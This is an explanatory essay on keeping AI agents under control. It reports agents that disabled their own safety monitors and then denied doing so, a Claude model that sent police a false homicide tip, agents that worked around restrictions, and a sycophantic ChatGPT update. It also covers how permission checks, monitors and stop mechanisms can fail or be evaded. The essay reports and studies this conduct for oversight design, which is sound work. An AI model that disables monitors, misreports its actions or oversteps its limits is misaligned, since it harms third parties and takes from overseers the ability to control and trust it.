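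Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and read routine instructions as permission not to. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with the monitoring off.

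Zeal explains why the agent removed the monitor better than it explains the agent's denial. An agent that thought it had permission had no need to hide what it did, although its report could also have been a mistake. To help distinguish zeal from evasion, researchers could give agents the same "no messages" instruction in a system with several kinds of automatic alert. An agent that reads instructions too broadly should switch off a warning about a full disk as readily as one about its own behavior. If it mostly switches off warnings about its own behavior, evasion becomes more likely. OpenAI says it is developing evaluations of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

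Anthropic published its own report on October 9. In one case, a Claude model practicing tasks on randomly chosen web pages submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive but, according to Anthropic, "did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

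None of the four failures fits this case well. The model may have followed every instruction it had, in which case the fault was a gap in the rule, as when X's limits on Grok left out the website. The model had to work out for itself that a false tip is, arguably, destructive. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions another case in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission.

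Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, where Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than incidents it had reported earlier in the year. It is changing how it trains its models, but acknowledges that such training is not yet enough on its own, at least in the short term. It has therefore cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet and built tools that blocked all the reported cases in testing. That result is encouraging but limited, since Anthropic built the tools after it knew about those cases.

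### How well do models keep to instructions over long tasks?

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave agents a goal at the start of a long task and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model tested drifted to some degree. As the text grew longer, the models became more likely to continue the pattern of their recent actions, even when it conflicted with the original goal.

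In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified keywords. With all 500, the best models included only 68 percent. Leaving out a keyword is a much smaller failure than deleting an inbox, so this result is weak evidence of how often agents break safety rules. But it suggests that adding a rule to a long list can make a model more likely to miss some of them.

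These models are old, and newer ones probably do better on the same tests. But people also give newer models much longer tasks. OpenAI found in 2026 that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. When it trained the long-running model specifically to remember them, the model followed its instructions for longer. OpenAI did not publish figures for either finding.

Long tasks also require a very low error rate because small chances of failure compound, as they did with the 70 agreements the Oakland project needed. An agent that respects a rule in 99.9 percent of its actions has only about a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 actions without a violation. This assumes that violations are independent, which they probably are not. An agent that has lost an instruction may break it at every later step, as OpenClaw seems to have done, while one that still has it may never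 break it. The same average violation rate can therefore come from many agents that each break a rule once or a few that break it repeatedly, and a benchmark that reports only the average will not distinguish them.

Reports from actual use show what kinds of failure occur, but not how common they are. TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions* describes findings, reported by the Guardian, from researchers who counted nearly 700 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which agents acted against their users' orders. Reported misbehavior rose fivefold over the period. Some of that increase could be because more people used agents, or because more users posted about failures. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of tasks that agents completed without trouble, which nobody has collected.

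*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalog kept by an evaluation group, scores each case by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its intended scope and by what it did to conceal this. Twenty-five cases involve elements of both. In none of these did the agent take effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from the logs, so the group concludes that routine monitoring could catch them all. OpenAI's October cases make that conclusion less reassuring, because in those cases the agents weakened the monitoring.

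### Should a rule live in the model or around it?

A company can give a model a rule through training and written guidance, or enforce the rule in the surrounding software, which can refuse to run a command the model issues. Most companies do some of both, but they disagree about which to rely on more.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved their written guidance from detailed rules toward judgment. *Claude's new constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, explains to the model why it should behave in certain ways, whereas an earlier version listed separate principles. It keeps a few firm rules for especially high-stakes matters. If aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritize not undermining human oversight. OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, the most basic of which is faithfulness to human intent. An instruction is ordinarily the clearest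 sign of what a person wants, but the model should serve the intent behind it. OpenAI argues that capable models need judgment for situations their instructions don't cover.

The Philadelphia tip supports this approach. Whoever wrote the list of forbidden actions did not think of police tip forms, and the next list will omit something else. A model that understood why the listed actions were harmful could have recognized that inventing a witness was harmful too. The "no messages" case also supports it, because the person who gave that instruction plainly did not mean to silence the security team.

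Guidance still depends on the model's interpretation, which is what went wrong in these cases. The agents that weakened their monitors considered whether to preserve them and decided wrongly. Asking a model to serve the intent behind an instruction also gives it more room to depart from the wording, which is dangerous when the wording was right. These incidents don't fairly test either document, because Anthropic released the model that sent the tip before it published the constitution, and OpenAI made its revision after its October incidents.

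A permission check instead tests the command the agent is about to send, regardless of why the agent is sending it. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) built *AgentSpec*, a language for writing such checks. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For Yue's inbox, the trigger could be any command to delete an email, the condition could be that she has not approved it, and the response could be to stop and ask her. Compaction can't remove the rule because it is in the program, not in the model's text.

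*AgentSpec* prevented more than 90 percent of unsafe actions by agents that write and run code, and all hazardous actions in tests with simulated household robots. Its checks took milliseconds. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses similar rules to limit which tools an agent may use and with what inputs. For example, a rule might let an email agent send messages only to people inside the firm. The researchers tested it against attacks that plant false instructions in material agents read, and report that it reduced the success rate to zero on their benchmarks.

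These results are strong for harms that somebody has described in advance. They are weaker evidence about an agent that misreads its own user's orders, because *Progent*'s tests concerned outside attackers. A permission check would also have stopped the false tip only by luck. A rule against submitting forms would have worked, but it would also have blocked most search boxes. Allowing search boxes while forbidding tip forms requires either a person who thought of tip forms in advance or a program that can judge what a form is for. That program would probably be another language model, which could also misread the situation.

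The choice therefore depends largely on the harm. A permission check works well for database deletion, which is easy to recognize from the command itself and may be impossible to undo. A simple check cannot judge whether a message is misleading, because that depends on what the message says and who will read it. To prevent misleading messages, the company has to rely mostly on guidance and accept that it will sometimes fail.

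After the incidents it described in July, OpenAI added a third measure, a monitor that reviews an agent's whole course of action and can pause the session so the user can check it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier misbehavior, the new safeguards caught considerably more of it, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Such a monitor can catch a harmful sequence of steps that each look acceptable. However, it has to infer what the user wanted, so it has some of the weaknesses of guidance as well as the strengths of an outside check.

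### The permission check is an actuator too

The permission layer is an actuator for whoever wrote the rule, and it can fail the way Microsoft's label check or Knight Capital's router did. An engineer might write a rule for the "delete" command and forget that the agent can also move emails to a folder that empties itself every night.

Somebody also has to translate the user's order into a rule. Few people would write a formal rule before asking an agent to tidy their inbox, so researchers have tried having language models write the rules. In the *AgentSpec* tests with household robots, about 96 percent of the actions that model-written rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed about 29 percent of the hazardous actions. Self-driving cars with model-written rules still broke the law in three of eight scenarios. The agent can no longer misread the order while it works, but the model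 may already have misread it when writing the rule. The user can at least inspect the rule before the task begins.

Requiring the user's approval avoids some of this translation, but it takes the user's time. If Yue's agent had asked separately about each of 200 emails, she might soon have approved them without looking. If it had asked once for permission to delete "everything old", she would have needed to know which emails that included. A list of proposed deletions, which she had originally asked for, would have been quicker to check, provided the software then deleted only those emails.

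In OpenAI's October cases, the agents were working on code that included their own monitoring and had enough access to change it. A permission check offers little protection if the agent can edit the rules, turn off the program that applies them or launch a new copy without them. The company has to keep these out of the agent's reach, even when the agent's task is to repair the system they belong to, a requirement that matters less for a valve or a router. This will sometimes slow legitimate repairs, because a person will have to make or approve the change. OpenAI says it is working on making its monitors harder for models to disable.

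## AI stops, rollbacks and rules that take effect too late

An AI agent that obeys every order to stop can still do a lot of damage before the order arrives. Whoever gives the order has limited time to notice the problem, decide what to do and get the agent to halt. With an agent, that may be a few seconds. A company withdrawing a faulty model usually has days, while a legislature may have years but needs most of them to act.

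### Thirty actions in a minute

Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop, takes one action every 2 seconds, and starts refunding people who never bought anything. A person watching it needs 60 seconds to notice the fault, confirm it and stop the agent. By then the agent has taken 60 / 2 = 30 actions, or 300 if ten copies have the same fault. Most of the delay is the person's reaction time. Cutting that to 30 seconds would prevent 15 actions, while a stop button that works in 0.01 seconds instead of 1 second would prevent at most one.

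What the stop can still prevent depends on how far each refund has gone.

| When the stop arrives | Effect on the refund | What else somebody has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has not ordered the refund | It never happens | Nothing |
| The refund is waiting in the payment system's queue | None | Cancel the queue |
| The bank has paid the refund | None | Ask for the money back |
| The agent has promised the refund by email | None | Send a correction, and perhaps pay anyway |

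Refunds stay in the queue after the agent stops because the queue belongs to another program, which pays whatever is in it without checking whether the agent is still running. But the queue also gives people time to cancel refunds. If the payment system sends a batch every ten minutes and the fault starts just after a batch goes out, a person who stops the agent after a minute has nine minutes left to cancel all 30 refunds. The shop could hold every refund for ten minutes, although honest customers would wait longer.

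A stop command should go to the program that runs the agent and to the accounts the agent uses. Typing "stop" into the conversation is less reliable, as OpenClaw's user found, because the model still has to read the message and act on it.

Definitions of control over AI don't always mention speed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describes the risk of people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", but sets no time limit for the shutdown to work. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* defines people as having lost control if they can no longer halt or reverse an AI's changes soon enough to prevent serious harm. Under that definition, a developer with a working stop button could still have lost control if the stop takes effect too late.

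An agent that takes one action every 2 seconds and goes on to other tasks could take 900 more actions during the modeled developer's 30-minute wait for human review. For its most autonomous agents, the developer also has a classifier that examines each action and blocks risky ones before they run. This removes the human delay, but according to the public documents behind the model, nobody had evaluated these classifiers against the developer's own list of ways serious harm could occur.

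### Withdrawing a ChatGPT update, April 2025

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives most of the timeline below. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) gives the date of the company's first statement.

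| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Started releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Finished the release |
| Sunday, April 27 | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its system prompt late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | Started returning users to the previous version |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Finished the return, after about 24 hours, and published a statement |

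The update was in use for about five days from the start of its release. OpenAI spent roughly three of them finding out that something was wrong and one restoring the old model. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, which means at least 71 million on an average day. Before the slower, complete rollback, OpenAI limited the harm by changing the system prompt, which took hours and, according to the company, removed much of the bad effect.

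OpenAI says the full rollback took a day because it had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. There is good reason for that caution, since Knight Capital's staff made the company's losses worse by restoring old software in a hurry. But a rollback changes only later answers, so it doesn't help a user who has already acted on bad advice.

The best chance to prevent this came before the release. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it and later described that decision as "the wrong call". Acting on the testers' doubts would have prevented all five days of the problem, compared with only one day for an instant rollback.

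A written rule had also failed to take effect. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the training for this update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company has since said it will treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

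### The race to patch PHP, October 2026

About 70 percent of websites run the programming language PHP on their servers. On October 21, 2026, PHP's developers released fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a server without logging in. In one of them, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at a specific moment left behind half-prepared data, which PHP later treated as valid.

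The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts that a developer saw the first signs of this flaw in 2024. Nobody then knew how to exploit it, and every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking other people's software. The security team needed consensus to decide and could not reach it, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported the same underlying flaw, and Calif showed that attackers could use it to run their own code. The fix came out 71 days after these reports.

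The PHP fix could protect a website only after the site's operator installed it. According to *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), the PHP project releases source code. Distributors such as Debian and Red Hat then have to build it into their own packages, and other suppliers build on those. The PHP team gave distributors the fix early and in secret so that everyone could release it together.

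The flaws' reference numbers leaked and began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC on October 20. The foundation says this was two days before the planned release, while *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) puts it at one day. One distributor, Chainguard, also published fixed packages more than six hours before the others.

A published fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. A researcher quoted by Greig (2026), in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*, expected most attackers to find the flaw this way in under an hour with AI. The estimate is plausible, since UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* describes a WordPress flaw that attackers were using 90 minutes after its fix came out.

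If an operator needs four hours to find and update every server, and attackers need one hour to begin attacking, servers are exposed for three hours, however diligent the operator is. Many operators could not have updated much faster. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes them spending the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it was installed.

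Taking a site offline takes minutes, so some operators did that while they waited. EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, shut down supporting services until it could patch them safely. 阿利恩 Alion's *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取* (2026) says that security agencies in Britain, the EU and the United States advised organizations that could not patch immediately to consider going offline. Yaktu's *Deux failles de PHP entraînent la mise hors ligne de nombreux sites* (2026) reports that several French ministries and the country's tax portal put up maintenance pages at the request of the national cybersecurity agency.

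A filter in front of the server was a less drastic stopgap. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, started blocking known forms of the attack at 03:02 UTC on October 21, 12 hours after the leak. The PHP team had been working with Cloudflare and similar firms beforehand so that they could have their filters ready.

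The first attempted attacks came on October 17, four days before the fix, and mass activity began shortly after its release, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Yet the expected wave of break-ins did not follow. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) credits the early, mostly secret distribution of the fix, and also luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. Many servers remained unpatched at the end of October. Roughly half of PHP sites use versions that the project no longer updates, although its developers helped coordinate fixes for some of those.

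*PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) raises the question of whether this was a false alarm. We can't tell from the absence of mass break-ins, because the closures and filters may have helped prevent them. It is fairer to judge operators by what they knew on the day. If closing a site costs $10,000 a day and a break-in would cost $1 million, a day's closure is worth it when the chance of a break-in that day is above 1 percent. A hospital or tax office with no fix installed could reasonably have put the chance higher, since attacks were already under way. A club with an online calendar would have lost less from either a break-in or a closure.

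### Eighteen months, five doublings

Laws have the longest delays. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended things their models do. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the trend holds for the eighteen months before a law passed today takes effect, the horizon would double five times, to about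 860 hours, or five months of full-time work.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 5 | 32 times |
| 7.2 months | 2.5 | 5.7 times |
| 12 months | 1.5 | 2.8 times |

METR's own figures leave the factor uncertain. Going from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is a doubling every 4.2 months, which would make the factor about 20, though the later figure comes from harder tasks. At METR's rate, each year of debate before the law passes adds another factor of ten.

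This is good evidence that lawmakers who write rules for current models will end up regulating very different ones. It is weaker evidence that the rules will be useless, because METR's tasks are largely software tasks and a model that can work 32 times as long is not necessarily 32 times as dangerous.

How much a delay matters depends largely on how the rule is written. Suppose a rule required approval for any model with a time horizon above 100 hours. At the current rate, leading models would pass that threshold in about seven months, so by the time the rule took effect, it would cover all of them instead of a few exceptional ones. An agency that had planned for a handful of applications would be overwhelmed. The power to place evaluators inside a company would stay useful much longer, because they could examine whatever models the company had, as long as their tests kept up with those models.

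The factor of 32 also doesn't show whether the law would take effect too late, because nobody knows when the worst harms would occur. An 18-month delay is acceptable if they are ten years away, but if they are one year away, the law would be too late even if Congress passed it tomorrow.

Some of the delay is useful, since an agency has to hire evaluators and companies have to learn what the law requires. But a delay doesn't guarantee that they will prepare. New York City began enforcing its law on hiring tools about a year and a half after passing it, and the agency in charge still had no reliable way to find violators.

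### What faster control costs

Limits set in advance take effect without waiting for someone to make a decision. The shop could let its agent pay five refunds and then make it wait for approval, so a person who arrives after a minute finds five bad refunds instead of 30. Legislators could similarly write a law whose stricter duties start when models reach a certain capability, rather than on a certain date.

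Somebody has to choose the limit before knowing what will go wrong. A limit that is too low delays legitimate work, and even one that suits today's agent may be wrong for its successor. A capability trigger also needs reliable measurement, and METR reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Developers would also have a reason to report capabilities just below the trigger.

An automatic cutoff is faster than any person but raises more false alarms. Suppose one action in 100,000 is harmful, and a cutoff catches nearly all of those but also stops one harmless action in 1,000. It will halt the agent by mistake about 100 times for each harmful action it stops. At one action every 2 seconds, that is nearly two needless stops an hour, and the staff may soon restart the agent without checking why it stopped. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* warns of a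 related drift, in which companies remove monitoring rules that have not caught anything real for a long time.

The same paper cites a more encouraging figure from OpenAI, whose monitoring of internal coding agents produced about 1,000 moderately serious alerts in five months. If each alert had stopped an agent, there would have been about seven stops a day, which would be tolerable for a company of that size. However, the monitor could review a finished conversation before raising an alert, whereas the decision to stop an agent has to be made while it is still working. Developers could also make stops less disruptive by handing the task to a weaker but more trusted model, or to a person, while somebody checks the alert.

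Staged release limits how many people a fault can reach before anybody notices it. If OpenAI had limited its update to 1 percent of its weekly users, the update would have reached 5 million people instead of 500 million. OpenAI did try the update on a small group first, but those users liked it, and a small trial is poor at finding faults that users enjoy rather than complain about.

Staging a security fix carries the opposite risk. The PHP team gave the fix to distributors before the public, which probably protected a great many sites. But more people then had to keep the secret, and everyone outside the group stayed exposed in the meantime. Staging is therefore safer for a new feature, which people can do without for a while, than for a repair.

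Delegating emergency powers reduces the time needed to make a decision. The French agency could ask ministries to close their websites without waiting for a new law. An AI company could name one person on each shift who may halt any agent without asking permission. Government powers would be slower because officials depend on reports. California gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, so an official who waited for the report could order a company to withdraw a model but could not stop an agent while it was acting.

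People with emergency powers can misuse them or panic. Officials may also become too timid to use the power after one false alarm, because a needless shutdown, like a ferry's late departure, is easier to see than a disaster prevented. A rule made in a hurry can outlive the emergency, since a legislature has no equivalent of OpenAI's 24-hour rollback. Making emergency orders expire after, say, 30 days unless a slower body confirms them would partly address this. PHP's developers, by contrast, delayed a fix for months, partly because they feared shipping the wrong one, and they have since started moving from consensus to majority votes.

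Of these remedies, only slower development gives everybody more time, including people who have not yet noticed the danger. If time horizons doubled every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, models would become 5.7 times as capable by this measure during an 18-month delay before a law took effect, instead of 32 times. The extra time helps only if somebody uses it. Most leading developers would also have to slow down together, or the others would set the pace of development.

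Slowing AI development could also hurt defenders, as the PHP race shows. Researchers working with AI discovered how dangerous the flaw was, and somebody was attempting attacks before the fix was public. Weaker AI would have left defenders worse off if it had delayed only the researchers, but it would have given them more time to retire old servers if it had delayed the attacker too. The effect of slowing down therefore depends on who gets the strongest models first. The SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but if that power is among the measures that start after 18 months, five more doublings could come first.
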